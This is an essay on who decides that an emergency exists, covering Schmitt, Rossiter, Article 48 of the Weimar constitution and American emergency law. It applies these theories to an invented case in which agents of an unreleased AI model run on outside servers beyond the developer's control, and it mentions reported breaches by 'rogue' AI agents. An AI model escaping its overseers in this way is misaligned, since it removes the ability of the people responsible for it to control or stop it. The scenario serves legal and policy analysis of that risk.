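# Who decides that there is an emergency: constitutional theories of the state of exception and the case of a dangerous AI system

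## What a state of exception is and what there is to decide

A state of exception is a period in which a government sets aside some of the ordinary legal limits on its power because of a grave danger. Lawyers usually call it a state of emergency. While it lasts, officials may watch people more closely than the law otherwise permits, stop them from travelling during an epidemic, or take over private property. In the Roman Republic, a consul could proclaim an emergency and appoint a dictator, who held extraordinary powers for six months. Many modern constitutions have a clause on emergencies. The American one has only a sentence on suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, and leaves the rest to statutes and to arguments about which powers come with the office of President.

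Gerstle and Isaac (2020) explain in *States of Exception in American History* that a government weakens the authority of its rules if it breaks them in order to save them, but may not survive to enforce them if it never breaks them. Germany between the wars shows how much depends on who holds emergency power. Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president rule by decree in a crisis. Karl Dietrich Bracher describes in *Crisis Government* how President Ebert used it in 1923 as a strictly temporary measure to protect the republic, and how after 1930, under President Hindenburg, government by decree under the same article became a habit that Hitler turned into a dictatorship.

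The political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar, in the opening chapter of Gerstle and Isaac's volume, defines a public emergency as a situation that threatens the state's capacity to respond to threats. On this definition, a forest fire becomes a public emergency only when the fire service can no longer cope, for example because the fire has cut the roads and exhausted the crews. Lazar also warns that people use "state of exception" in three senses. In the legal sense, it is a shift of power brought about by a declaration. She doesn't consider this very exceptional, since every liberal democracy has rules for crises. In the moral sense, it would be a time when officials no longer owe respect to anyone's rights, and she denies that such a time ever comes. The political sense comes from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who meant a threat to a people's whole way of life.

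### Five decisions

"Who decides that there is an emergency?" sounds like one question. Bracher broke it up: he asked who proclaims the emergency, what counts as one, which powers follow, what controls stay in place and how the whole thing ends. If one follows an emergency in order of time, and adds what happens when it is over, it contains these decisions:

1. Finding the facts. A finding, or certification, is the formal statement that the facts which justify emergency powers exist.
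2. Declaring the emergency. The declaration is the legal act that switches the powers on. The law may set a condition for it, the trigger.
3. Choosing the powers and using them.
4. Ending the emergency, unless the powers have a sunset, a date on which they lapse if nobody renews them.
5. Judging afterwards what the officials did.

Each can belong to somebody different. In Rome the consul declared, the dictator used the powers and the calendar took them away again.

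American law leaves more of these decisions to one person, the President. Under *50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651*, the National Emergencies Act of 1976, he declares a national emergency and must immediately inform Congress and publish the declaration. He may then use only powers that Congress has already granted in other statutes, and only after naming the provisions he relies on. The emergency ends when he proclaims its end, when Congress enacts a joint resolution to end it, or on its anniversary if he has not given notice that it continues. The anniversary rule is a weak sunset because the President, who would lose the powers, can renew the emergency himself. He can also veto a joint resolution, so Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to end an emergency that he wants to keep.

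According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, nothing in the National Emergencies Act beyond the word "emergency" limits what sort of event qualifies. The Congressional Research Service's *Definition of National Emergency under the National Emergencies Act* (2019), a briefing by the nonpartisan staff who advise Congress, traces this to the drafting of the bill. The House version would have required the President to find that a proclamation was essential to preserving the Constitution and to the country's defence, safety or well-being. A Senate committee struck out the requirement because its members thought the wording was vague and feared that a court might read it as a new grant of power to declare emergencies.

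Some of the statutes that a declaration activates do have conditions of their own. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most current American emergencies, applies only to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes in whole or substantial part from abroad. So the facts can matter more when the President chooses which power to use than when he declares the emergency.

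Judges are the last to consider whether there is an emergency, if they consider it at all. If someone challenges a declaration, they might hold that the existence of an emergency is not a question for a court, or that Congress meant to leave it to the President. Deference means that a court or legislature accepts the executive's judgment in place of its own. But the Congressional Research Service also points out that a court can sometimes rule on what officials did under an emergency statute without ruling on whether there was an emergency.

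Hawaii in the Second World War shows how separate the decisions about an emergency can be. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the civilian governor handed over power to the army, and army courts began to try civilians. A man named Spurlock was sentenced to five years' hard labour for a scuffle, without a trial. Lazar reports that the army repeatedly released prisoners like him just before their cases could reach the Supreme Court, apparently to avoid a ruling. In *Duncan v. Kahanamoku*, the Court eventually accepted that martial law could be lawful where public safety was at risk, but held that it did not give commanders unlimited authority. Military trials of civilians for ordinary crimes were illegal where civilian courts could safely open. A governor had made the declaration, generals had used the powers, and judges condemned part of that use without overturning the declaration.

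### Naming an emergency and declaring one

On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the President can formally declare an emergency under the 1976 Act, that no vote followed the speech, and that Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence had not moved since September. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when the new Congress meets with a Democratic majority.

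In the terms above, Sanders made something like a finding, though it had no legal standing. *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that he pointed to recent disruptions of air travel, banking and email and to security breaches by "rogue" AI agents, and said these could be the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns. *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* (Hindustan Times) quotes him as saying that he was no expert but listened to experts, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He said Hinton put the chance of human extinction from AI within a few decades at 10–20%. He acknowledged that AI might turn out well, but said he would rather be safe than sorry.

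The subheading of The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* describes the speech as a call on Donald Trump to act, but in the passages quoted beneath it, Sanders demands action from Congress. The difference matters because a declaration by the President would have moved power to the President. Sanders wanted Congress to pass a law in the ordinary way, only faster, and he used the word "emergency" to press for speed. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes the speech as part of a political playbook for an issue that no presidential hopeful will be able to avoid before 2028.

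The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied in a commentary that the claim invoked no emergency powers but could still do harm. It compared the senator's alarm with earlier fears, such as those over the Y2K computer bug and GPT‑2, a 2019 language model that now looks basic. It warned that if politicians call the present state of AI an emergency, the public may not believe them when a real one arrives, as in "boy who cried wolf". It accepted that a real emergency could arrive, for instance as a widespread cyberattack, and argued for settling beforehand how to limit the government's power if that happens.

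The worry about credibility is reasonable, because a public that has heard the word "emergency" too often will be slower to obey an order that deserves obedience. But the commentary is less fair to Sanders when it traces his alarm to people who "do not approve" of AI's progress, since he had cited breaches, outages and researchers' warnings. One could find that evidence too thin to establish an emergency and still accept that his alarm rests on more than disapproval. In the fable, the villagers could go and look for the wolf, but Cato does not address the harder problem of who would look for a dangerous AI system.

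Naming an emergency and declaring one in law can diverge in other ways. In May 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt proclaimed an "unlimited national emergency". Gerstle and Isaac conclude that the proclamation gave him no additional legal powers but almost certainly increased his control over industry and the armed forces in practice. A legal emergency can also outlast the danger that prompted it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the emergency Roosevelt declared in March 1933 to deal with the banking crisis was still in force in 1974.

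### An invented emergency

People seldom argue for long about whether an army has crossed the border or a river has burst its banks. A technological emergency can be harder to recognise, and not only because it is new. The public may notice that a bank's website is down but be unable to tell whether a rogue AI agent, a criminal or a bad software update caused it. Experts may disagree about how serious the emergency is, or whether there is one. A private company may be the first to know, and it holds the records and has commercial reasons to keep quiet about them. None of these features is unique to AI: an epidemic is also invisible at first, and the operator of a nuclear plant learns of a fault before the neighbours do. But an AI emergency could combine all these features before there is an agreed way to settle the argument, such as a blood test or a radiation counter.

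This report applies each theory of emergency power to the following invented case. A developer of frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) has a new model that it has not released. At hour 0 the company finds agents of this model, programs that carry out tasks without a person directing each step, running on servers outside its control. At hour 12 its staff put the chance of spreading harm at 40%. Only an order to switch off the machines they run on would stop the agents, and hospitals and banks also use those machines. On day 75 no agents are visible, but nobody can prove that none remain.

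The 40% is an estimate of danger, which does not by itself settle whether there is an emergency. Let *H* be the harm from spreading agents and *C* the harm from cutting off the hospitals and banks. If the order is certain to work and we simply compare expected harms, it is worth giving when 0.4 × *H* is greater than *C*, or when *H* is more than two and a half times *C*. The company's engineers are probably the best people to judge whether the 0.4 should be 0.2 or 0.7, but they have no special authority on how many interrupted operations are worth a reduced risk of something much worse. So there is a case for having one body estimate the danger and another declare the emergency. The obvious objection is that the agents keep running while the two bodies talk.

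The order will also be hard to judge afterwards. By the staff's own estimate, there is a six in ten chance that the harm would not spread even if nobody acted. An official who gives the order is therefore more likely than not to have cut off hospitals for a danger that would have passed, and if the agents vanish, nobody will be able to tell whether the harm would have spread without the order. Whether the emergency continues after day 75 depends on the burden of proof. An emergency that lasts until someone shows that the danger is gone may never end, but one that lapses unless someone shows that the danger continues would end then, perhaps with a few agents still hidden.

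The main theories differ on who would decide this case. Carl Schmitt held that no rule written beforehand can settle whether there is an emergency, and that whoever in fact decides is the sovereign. The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter accepted a constitutional dictatorship, meaning concentrated emergency power that the constitution permits, limits and ends, provided that the people who declare the emergency are not the ones who will govern it. The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule would leave the judgment to the executive and expect courts and legislatures to defer. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus would keep the whole response within the rule of law, with legislators and judges involved throughout. The legal scholar Oren Gross would have officials who see no lawful way to respond take extra-legal measures, breaking the law openly and then asking the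 public to approve or punish what they did.

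## Schmitt's claim that whoever decides on the exception is sovereign

Schmitt (1922) opened *Political Theology* with a definition: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Jurists used to define sovereignty as the highest power in a state, one that derives from no other power. Schmitt chose a different definition because, he remarked, people hardly ever argue about that abstract one, but they do argue about who decides what public order requires, and whether something threatens it, when they disagree.

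By "decides on", Schmitt meant both deciding whether a situation is exceptional and deciding what to do about it, as the political theorist Tracy Strong explains in the foreword to the English translation. His sovereign therefore declares the emergency, chooses which powers to use and says when it is over, and no court or parliament can overrule him. By "exception", Schmitt meant a crisis in which someone claims unlimited authority and suspends the whole legal order, which is rarer than an emergency decree or a police measure. He distinguished this from anarchy because the state continues to act and keeps some kind of order while the law recedes.

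### From rules to a ruler

The argument has five steps:

1. Legal rules work only in a normal situation.
2. Nobody can describe beforehand every danger that could destroy that situation, or every measure that might restore it.
3. So no rule can settle whether the normal situation has ended, or whether it has come back.
4. Somebody has to settle this, and also what to do in the meantime.
5. Whoever does so with final effect is sovereign, whatever title the constitution gives them.

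Schmitt's first step, that legal rules depend on a normal situation, is plausible. A rule that a prisoner must see a judge within two days can be followed only if there are judges, they can reach the courthouse and the guards will open the door. Schmitt wrote that no norm applies to chaos. He thought the normal situation was part of what makes a rule valid, and that lawyers were wrong to treat it as mere background.

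Somebody must decide because people disagree, as well as because there is danger. Every party to a political conflict claims to want the general good, so appealing to it settles nothing. A military bureaucracy, a self-governing community of merchants and a radical party will each have their own idea of what order is and what disturbs it. Schmitt took from the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin the idea that a single person or body must have the last word. Bodin asked what would happen if a prince had to consult a senate or the people before setting a law aside in an emergency. He thought the result would be absurd, because sometimes the prince would rule and sometimes the people. Schmitt praised him for resolving the question by making sovereignty indivisible.

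Schmitt also had a particular dispute in mind, which the German public law scholar Anna-Bettina Kaiser recounts in the collection *Is Carl Schmitt Still Relevant to Contemporary Public Law?* by Kumm, Kaiser and colleagues (2025). Between 1859 and 1866, the king of Prussia wanted a larger army and the lower house of parliament refused to pay for it. The budget needed the consent of the king and both houses, and the constitution had no rule for resolving a disagreement between them. Two leading commentators, Georg Meyer and Gerhard Anschütz, concluded that public law stops at this point. Schmitt thought public law became interesting here, since somebody would go on governing with or without a budget, and a theory of the state ought to explain who was entitled to do so.

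The Prussian case is a slightly odd example for Schmitt to use, because it involved a foreseeable quarrel rather than a danger too strange to foresee. The drafters had failed to say who would prevail, and one more sentence in the constitution could have settled it. A gap of this sort is no reason to think such sentences are impossible to write.

### Being obeyed and being entitled to obedience

Schmitt's definition conflates a factual claim with a normative one. The factual claim is that to find out who holds supreme power in a country, you should look past the offices listed in its constitution and ask who could set the law aside in a crisis and get away with it. This is often good advice. The normative claim is that this person has authority, so their decision binds people and can found a legal order. Schmitt made this claim when he wrote that authority does not need law to produce law.

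Schmitt knew that authority doesn't follow from power. In the same book he repeated Rousseau's remark that a robber's pistol is also a form of power, and said that power proves nothing in law. He called the connection between actual power and the legally highest power the fundamental problem of sovereignty. The five steps don't solve it. They show at most that somebody will end up deciding, and a person can decide, as the robber does, without having any legal authority.

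Lars Vinx, a legal theorist, challenges this point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, arguing that many Western democracies may have nobody who could in fact suspend the entire law. Such countries might cope badly with an extreme emergency, but it would be bizarre to say that they have no legal order. Vinx concludes that Schmitt must have meant that a legal order is no longer *legitimate* once no sovereign guarantees the normal situation, not that every legal system needs a sovereign to exist. The claim about legitimacy is far more ambitious and would need a separate argument.

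The argument also has a logical gap. Even if somebody has the last word in every emergency, it doesn't follow that the same person or body has it every time, just as everyone has a mother but no one woman is everyone's mother. A general might prevail in an invasion, a central bank in a financial panic and a supreme court in a disputed election. Bodin thought divided sovereignty was absurd, but countries do live under it.

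The person who decides is less free than Schmitt's definition suggests. As Vinx points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sovereign can hardly suspend the law if his view of the emergency bears no relation to what other people think. He needs the support of a large or powerful part of the population. In a divided society, where the need for a decision is greatest, he will have to side with one group's idea of what is normal and will probably use force against people who hold another.

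### Saving a constitution and replacing it

A year earlier Schmitt had published a more careful book, *Dictatorship* (Schmitt, 1921). During the First World War he had worked in the Munich army administration that enforced martial law, and he was still there in spring 1919, when revolutionaries proclaimed a soviet republic in the city and troops crushed it. The book traces the history of emergency power from Rome onwards and distinguishes two kinds of power that were both called dictatorship.

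A commissarial dictator suspends the constitution to protect it. He acts on a commission, as the Roman dictator did, and his power ends when the job is done. Schmitt's modern example was Abraham Lincoln, who argued during the American Civil War that one may suspend a constitution temporarily to save it. Schmitt compared this kind of dictatorship to self-defence. Lawmakers can't specify in advance which blow a person may strike, because that depends on the attack, but self-defence still has legal limits, since there must be an attack and the defence must respond to it. Likewise, the commissarial dictator has a concrete enemy to defeat and a known condition to restore.

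A sovereign dictator wants to abolish the existing constitution. He appeals to a better one that doesn't exist yet and tries to create the conditions for it. Schmitt thought this was more than plain force because the dictator claims to exercise constituent power, the power to make constitutions, on the people's behalf. During the French Revolution, the Abbé Sieyès had spread the idea that this power belongs to the people, and that no constitution can bind them because every constitution comes from them. In Schmitt's view, Cromwell wasn't a sovereign dictator, since he claimed his commission from God. Schmitt did count the German National Assembly of 1919, which held unlimited power while it wrote the Weimar constitution and lost that power when the constitution came into force.

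On this theory, the people's will has no definite content until somebody acting in their name defines it. Schmitt saw this and described a dictator who also dictates to the people, his own superior. With the old constitution gone and no new one in force, the people have no procedure for saying that he has misunderstood them. Anyone with enough soldiers can claim this sort of commission. The contrast with the commissarial dictator is still useful, but it depends on what the dictator intends, and one who intends to replace the constitution has every reason to say he is rescuing it until he has finished.

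Scholars disagree about how far Schmitt changed his mind between *Dictatorship* (1921) and *Political Theology* (1922). Kaiser, in the collection by Kumm and colleagues, thinks he changed it a great deal. Schmitt ended *Dictatorship* with a warning about the emergency article of the Weimar constitution and a plea to read it narrowly. In *Political Theology* he dropped the warnings about sovereign dictators and treated the exception as something no law could govern. He also wrote there that the exception is to jurisprudence what the miracle is to theology, though a year earlier he had denied that dictatorship was a miracle.

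Kaiser also accuses Schmitt of distorting the concept. "State of exception" was a technical term in German law, descended from the French state of siege, for a provision that let the executive take necessary measures and suspend certain rights in a serious crisis. Schmitt reserved it for the suspension of the whole legal order. Ordinary law obviously can't handle an exception defined as total catastrophe, but most of the emergencies that governments declare are far less severe. Kaiser mentions the Covid pandemic, when governments restricted freedom of movement and assembly while the legal order as a whole stayed in force.

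Strong reports that the political theorist John McCormick considers the later book a repudiation of much that was valuable in the earlier one. Strong disagrees, because he thinks *Political Theology* is about what underlies both kinds of dictatorship. That may well be what Schmitt intended, but something important was lost. The sovereign of 1922 has no task set by somebody else, so one cannot ask whether he has carried it out, as one can with the commissarial dictator.

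### Article 48

One can check the theory against the Weimar Republic's emergency clause, Article 48 of the 1919 constitution. If public security and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, the president could take the measures necessary to restore them, with the help of the army if need be. For this purpose he could also suspend seven listed basic rights, including freedom of the press. A minister had to countersign his measures, and the president had to report them at once to the Reichstag, the national parliament, and withdraw them if it demanded. The article left the details to a later law. Schmitt noted that none of the politicians who relied on that law being passed imagined in 1919 that many years might go by without it.

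Friedrich Ebert, the first president and a Social Democrat, invoked the article more than a hundred times by 1923, as Kaiser writes in the collection by Kumm and colleagues. In October 1923, for instance, he used it to suspend the government of Saxony, one of the federal states. Kaiser thinks the young republic might have collapsed if Ebert had not invoked the article. Hindenburg and Hitler later used it against the republic.

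Most German constitutional lawyers thought that the article's list of seven rights limited everything the president did, so that he had to respect every other provision of the constitution. Schmitt attacked this view in a 1924 lecture, which he later printed with *Dictatorship*. He argued that the list limited only the power to *suspend* rights, pointing out that the general power to take measures came first in the drafting and that the federal states' representatives added the list afterwards. Suspending a provision means declaring that it temporarily has no force. The president could also act against a provision in a single case without suspending it, just as a pardon leaves the criminal law in force. On this view, an order removing particular officials in a crisis could be legal, but a decree that cut the civil service across the board to save money would be illegal, because it would suspend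 the constitutional guarantee of civil servants' rights, which wasn't on the list.

His colleagues received the lecture badly, and his reading did give the president wide discretion, but he had found an absurdity in the official position. The government insisted that the list restrained the president, yet accepted that the article let him attack cities with poison gas. Schmitt observed that a president would hardly need permission to ban a newspaper if he could have every journalist shot and every printing works destroyed.

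In the same lecture he set out limits on the president's power that are hard to reconcile with *Political Theology*. The president could not use Article 48 to extend his own term, to govern without ministers who had the confidence of the Reichstag, to prevent an election or to turn the republic into a monarchy. He could take measures, meaning steps fitted to a particular situation, but could not rewrite the constitution. Schmitt also said that the president of a republic can never be sovereign in the way a monarch is. So in 1924 he described a constitution in which someone decides on the exception without being sovereign. He added that destroying the constitution through Article 48 might be *politically* possible, just as a French president had overthrown his country's constitution in 1851, but would not be lawful.

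The Reichstag could demand that the president withdraw his emergency measures, but Article 25 let him dissolve it, with sixty days to hold new elections. Until then, only a standing committee remained to protect parliament's rights, and it could neither make this demand nor vote the government out. Schmitt described the result as profoundly odd for a republic. The president could dissolve parliament when it tried to stop him, so the check on him worked only as long as he tolerated it. He also both declared the emergency and exercised the emergency powers, a combination that Clinton Rossiter's rule forbids.

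This does not prove Schmitt's view that written limits give way to whoever really decides. The drafters gave parliament the power to revoke emergency measures and the president the power to dissolve parliament, and they could have avoided the conflict by forbidding dissolution while such measures were in force. A president might have broken that rule, but ministers, judges and officers would have known that he was breaking it, whereas a president who dissolved the Reichstag under Article 25 could point to the text.

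### The president as guardian

Schmitt himself wanted to rely on the president more. In *The Guardian of the Constitution*, written in the republic's last years, he argued that the head of the executive, not a constitutional court, should protect the constitution. By 1932 he feared, with good reason, that a radical party would win power through elections and then use the law to stop other parties from doing the same. George Schwab, his translator, explains in the introduction to *Political Theology* that Schmitt wanted to give an equal chance only to parties committed to the constitution, and looked to Hindenburg to use his powers to the full. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, however, Schmitt's defence of the constitution is at times barely distinguishable from a call for a more authoritarian one.

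Schmitt joined the Nazi party in May 1933, after Hitler had come to power. He defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence, until rivals who considered him a turncoat pushed him out of his position of power in 1936. He reissued *Political Theology* in this period and told readers that he had cut only inessential passages. Schwab noticed that the cuts included the favourable references to Erich Kaufmann, a Jewish former friend.

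Historians still argue about whether ambition or conviction drew Schmitt to the Nazis. Neither motive would refute the five steps, since an argument can be good whatever the character of the person making it. But his career does show that his 1922 definition gives no reason to prefer a president who saves the constitution to a chancellor who abolishes it. Both count as sovereign if they successfully decide on the exception, and Schmitt would have needed the distinction he had drawn in 1921 to prefer one to the other.

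### Can a rule name the person who decides?

Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist whom Schmitt most wanted to refute, denied that any sovereign person stands behind the law. For Kelsen, the state is the legal order. A policeman may arrest you because a rule authorises him, a higher rule authorises the people who made that rule, and so on up to a basic norm. On this view, a president who declares an emergency also exercises a competence, a legal power that a rule attaches to his office, and without that rule his orders would have no legal force. Schmitt replied that rules determine how to decide, but never who should decide. He borrowed a comparison from Thomas Hobbes, who noted that the saddler's art serves the rider's, but nobody concludes that each saddler must obey every rider.

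The reply doesn't work, because a rule can specify who decides. Vinx points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that modern legal systems contain norms of competence, which settle who may interpret and apply the other norms. Schmitt stressed that a final decision can be wrong and still bind, but that doesn't make the judges on a final court sovereign. A judge who has to decide what "reasonable care" means on an icy road also adds something that isn't in the statute, but if that were enough for sovereignty, every traffic court would be sovereign.

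Schmitt has a better answer, which is that norms of competence are rules too. If rules fail in chaos, so does the rule that names the president. Yet he also wrote that a constitution can at most indicate who may act in an extreme emergency, and this concedes more than he seems to have noticed. Listing the dangers takes foresight, but choosing an official, setting a deadline or flatly prohibiting something does not, so the argument that nobody can foresee everything doesn't count against any of these three. The Romans could settle that a consul would appoint the dictator, and that the dictator would be gone after six months, without knowing which enemy was coming. Schmitt himself could say in 1924 that no crisis would entitle the president to extend his own term, without predicting the crises of the 1930s.

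Such rules can still fail. The official may be dead, may be a traitor, or may stay on after his time has run out. Schmitt considered a president who refuses to declare an exception during a coup, and thought that the government might then act to save the constitution, even against the president. But a sovereign depends on other people just as these rules do, since his decisions have no effect if his soldiers go home. A rule that names who decides can't enforce itself, but it lets soldiers, civil servants and bank managers reach the same answer about whose orders to follow when they can't meet to discuss it.

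Among later writers, Posner and Vermeule draw on Schmitt to argue that the executive should decide whether there is an emergency, while Dyzenhaus denies that an emergency calls for any power outside the law.

### The invented AI emergency

Schmitt never considered anything like the hypothetical emergency, in which agents of an unreleased model are running on servers that hospitals and banks also use. The analysis below applies his ideas to that case and is not his own view.

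Suppose a statute lets the president order the machines off once a named certifier, say the head of a safety agency, finds that an AI system is spreading beyond anyone's control. The statute can't describe every way a model might escape, so somebody still has to judge whether these agents, at 40%, are what the legislators had in mind. Schmitt would be right that the judgment remains, though the statute has moved it to the certifier.

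The statute can't stop someone else from deciding first. The firm that owns the servers might shut them down at hour 3, or a state governor might send police to the building at hour 5. The developer might tell nobody until hour 12, which amounts to deciding there is no emergency yet. But the statute still affects what happens next. The technicians know they needn't obey the governor, the hospital knows whom to sue, and the certifier can say that the machines should come back on.

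In the example, the developer can't stop the agents itself because they run elsewhere. Suppose instead that they need a digital key from the company's servers to keep working, and a manager cancels it at hour 2. She has decided, in the everyday sense, that there is an emergency and what to do about it. She hasn't done so in Schmitt's sense, because she has switched off her company's product under the ordinary law of property and contract, and a customer who loses money can take her to court the next week. Schmitt defined sovereignty as a monopoly on the last decision, expressly not as a monopoly on coercion, and the power to shut the agents down is closer to coercion.

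The case is harder if the president orders the company to cancel the key and it refuses because it thinks the danger is small and the harm to its customers would be large. If the police can make it comply by the evening, it has only caused a delay, although even an afternoon's delay may be decisive when agents are spreading. If nobody can make it comply, its opinion that there is no emergency has prevailed over the state's, and on Schmitt's factual claim the state has lost its monopoly on the decision. The company hasn't gained that monopoly, because it can only block one measure. It can't suspend a law, give orders to the hospitals or declare that things are back to normal. Nobody in the country can then take the whole decision, which is the possibility that Schmitt's theory handles worst. His definition also doesn't help to answer whether a company *ought* to have such a veto.

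Schmitt's earlier distinction between commissarial and sovereign dictatorship is more useful here. A president who has the machines switched off for three weeks and then hands them back acts as a commissarial dictator. If he takes permanent control of every data centre in the country and postpones an election because agents might interfere with it, then whatever his stated reason, he is acting as a sovereign dictator and building a different constitution.

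On day 75 nobody can see any agents, but nobody can prove that they are gone. No fact will settle whether the situation is normal, so Schmitt would say that someone must decide. But if the statute makes the order lapse on day 90, the hospitals get their machines back without anyone having to find the last agent or certify that none remain. The president might keep the machines off on day 91, and the technicians might obey him. Schmitt could then correctly say who was in charge, but the president would still be breaking the law.

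## Rossiter's rule that those who declare an emergency must not govern it

Schmitt left the whole decision on an emergency to one sovereign. Clinton Rossiter agreed that democracies concentrate power in a crisis, but he did not want the person who uses that power to decide when its use begins or ends. He published *Constitutional Dictatorship* in 1948, soon after Americans had lived through four years of rationing, price control, suppression of seditious periodicals and, in Hawaii, military rule.

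### Strong government for a short time

Rossiter started from a question that Lincoln put to Congress in July 1861: must a government be either too strong for its people's liberties or too weak to survive? He answered no, and argued as follows:

1. Constitutional governments rely on debate, compromise and divided powers. These suit peaceful times and often fail in a great crisis.
2. So in a crisis a democracy has to change its government temporarily, as far as it must to overcome the danger. The government gets more power and the people have fewer rights.
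3. The stronger government may have no purpose except to preserve the country's independence, its constitution and its people's liberties. When the crisis goes, so does the strong government.

Rossiter added economic depression to the obvious crises of war and rebellion, because the slump of the early 1930s had led many democracies to adopt methods he considered dictatorial. He thought every free state had always had some way of concentrating power, and that a state without one did not survive its first real crisis. On this view, the practical task is to keep the power temporary and defensive, and it is pointless to ask whether democracies should ever concentrate it.

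His history supports this general claim better than it supports any particular measure. Winning a war after taking ten drastic steps doesn't show that all ten were needed. Rossiter listed the forcible removal of American citizens from the Pacific coast among the wartime actions that had seemed necessary and proper at the time. William Quirk, the law professor who introduced the 2002 edition of Rossiter's book, calls the internment of 70,000 citizens of Japanese ancestry probably the country's greatest abuse of emergency power. The United States was still a democracy in 1948, as Rossiter said, but it could presumably have won the war and remained a democracy without interning them.

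Rossiter used "dictatorship" in his title to mean the old Roman office, but he stretched the word to cover everything from martial law to a British war cabinet, and admitted that it was a "rag-bag phrase". Ogden (1949), in *Book Reviews and Notices*, thought he was open to criticism for lumping together so many kinds of vigorous executive action. Rossiter had made a similar complaint about Schmitt, whose commissarial dictators included both Lincoln and Wallenstein, a general of the Thirty Years' War. In the preface to the 1963 edition, Rossiter wrote that if he were starting again, he would probably use the term only for martial law and its continental counterpart, the state of siege.

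### The Roman model

The Romans divided executive power between two consuls, each of whom could veto the other. The tribunes, who protected the common people, could veto both, and a citizen could appeal to an assembly against a severe sentence. These checks protected Romans against a bad consul, but they hindered the quick decisions needed to run an army when an enemy threatened the city.

Rossiter describes how the Romans appointed a dictator. If the Senate was convinced that the republic was in grave danger and that the ordinary officials could not save it, it could propose that the consuls appoint one. The consuls could also raise the idea themselves, but they needed the Senate's approval. They then named somebody together, or drew lots for the right to name him, and neither the tribunes nor the other consul could veto the choice. A consul could not name himself, and no dictator ever named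 another. A formal law conferred the dictator's authority and stated its purpose. The procedure rarely took more than two or three days.

The Senate judged that a dictator was necessary, a consul chose him, and a third man, usually a private citizen, held the power. He could call every man in Rome into the army, issue decrees with the force of law and execute people without appeal. But he could stay for no more than six months, or until the term of the officials who had named him ended, if that came sooner. The limit was six months because the early Romans fought only in summer. By convention he resigned as soon as he had finished his task. He needed the Senate's consent to take money from the treasury, and he had no authority to start an offensive war, judge civil lawsuits or change the constitution he was defending.

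Rossiter counted about ninety Roman dictatorships in three hundred years, of which some fifty dealt with military crises. Others had smaller purposes, such as holding elections when the regular officials were away. In 363 BC, during a plague, Lucius Manlius Imperiosus was made dictator to drive a nail, a religious rite meant to calm the gods. He decided that Rome had chosen him for his military talents and began to act as a full dictator. The tribunes all opposed him, and he had to resign, partly because everyone knew he had been appointed only to drive the nail.

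The Senate also turned to a dictator at least four times to deal with unrest among the plebeians, the common people, who were demanding equality with the patrician families. Rossiter thought that in several of these cases the dictator saved the state as well as the patricians' position. But separating the two roles by law is a weak check when the people who fill them want the same thing. It can't have reassured many plebeians, because the senators who saw an emergency and the dictator who dealt with it shared an interest in keeping them down.

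Popular distrust eventually weakened the office. By 300 BC citizens could appeal against a dictator's sentences, and near the end of the third century the tribunes gained a veto over him. The last dictator with a military task left office in 216 BC, and the last of any kind in 202. Sulla and then Julius Caesar revived the title in the first century BC with all the powers of the old office but without its restraints, and nobody else could limit their terms. Sulla was formally appointed, but his army controlled Rome, so nobody was free to refuse him.

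Rossiter called the Roman dictator "as absolute a ruler as could well be imagined". But the historian Benjamin Straumann, whose work is discussed in New Rambler Review's *The Safety of the People Is the Supreme Law*, argues that the emergency dictatorship was part of the Roman legal order and subject to it. He reads Cicero's maxim about the people's safety in the same way, as a principle that guided the consuls in following the law and did not place them above it. Rossiter's own list of restrictions fits Straumann's view better than it fits Rossiter's description of the dictator as absolute.

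*Why Rome Didn't Bark in the Night* describes the Romans as cautious about using the dictatorship but untroubled about its legitimacy, because they consciously kept their whole constitution flexible. Americans, by contrast, use emergency powers often but remain suspicious of them. If that is right, a modern country could copy the six-month limit exactly and get a different result. Rossiter's claim that no dictator before Sulla ever broke the time limit is also uncertain, because the early record is partly legend. He admitted this about its most famous hero, Cincinnatus, who supposedly left his plough, defeated the enemy and was home again after sixteen days.

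### Three forms and eleven criteria

Rossiter found three forms of crisis government in the modern democracies. Executive dictatorship is used against sudden violence, above all rebellion. The government declares martial law or a state of siege, and soldiers restore order while the legislature supervises if it can meet. Legislative dictatorship is used mainly in economic crises. Parliament passes an enabling act that lets the executive make laws by decree for a time. War government combines the two and adds whatever else seems necessary for total war, such as conscription and state control of industry.

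Whatever the form, Rossiter wanted citizens to judge it by the same eleven criteria. The first three concern its beginning:

1. It should be necessary, or even indispensable, to preserving the state and its constitution.
2. The people who will hold the emergency power should never make the decision to begin it.
3. No government should begin it without making specific provision for its end.

The next four concern its conduct, though Rossiter applied the requirement of legality to the beginning as well:

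4. Every use of emergency power, and every change in how the government works, should have a basis in the constitution or the law.
5. The government should invade no right and alter no procedure more than it absolutely must to overcome the particular crisis.
6. Its measures should not be permanent in character or effect.
7. The people who carry it on should represent every part of the citizenry that wants to defend the constitution.

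The last four concern the end and what follows it:

8. Officials should answer afterwards for everything they did.
9. The people who hold the emergency power should never make the decision to end it.
10. It should not outlast the crisis.
11. The country should then return as completely as possible to the conditions that existed before.

Rossiter did not treat all of these rules as equally firm. He admitted that a broadly representative emergency government was often only a pious hope, especially under a president. He also allowed an exception to the ban on permanent measures. The Emancipation Proclamation was meant to last, and Rossiter thought Lincoln had a moral right to issue it to save the Union, provided that the people or their representatives eventually approved.

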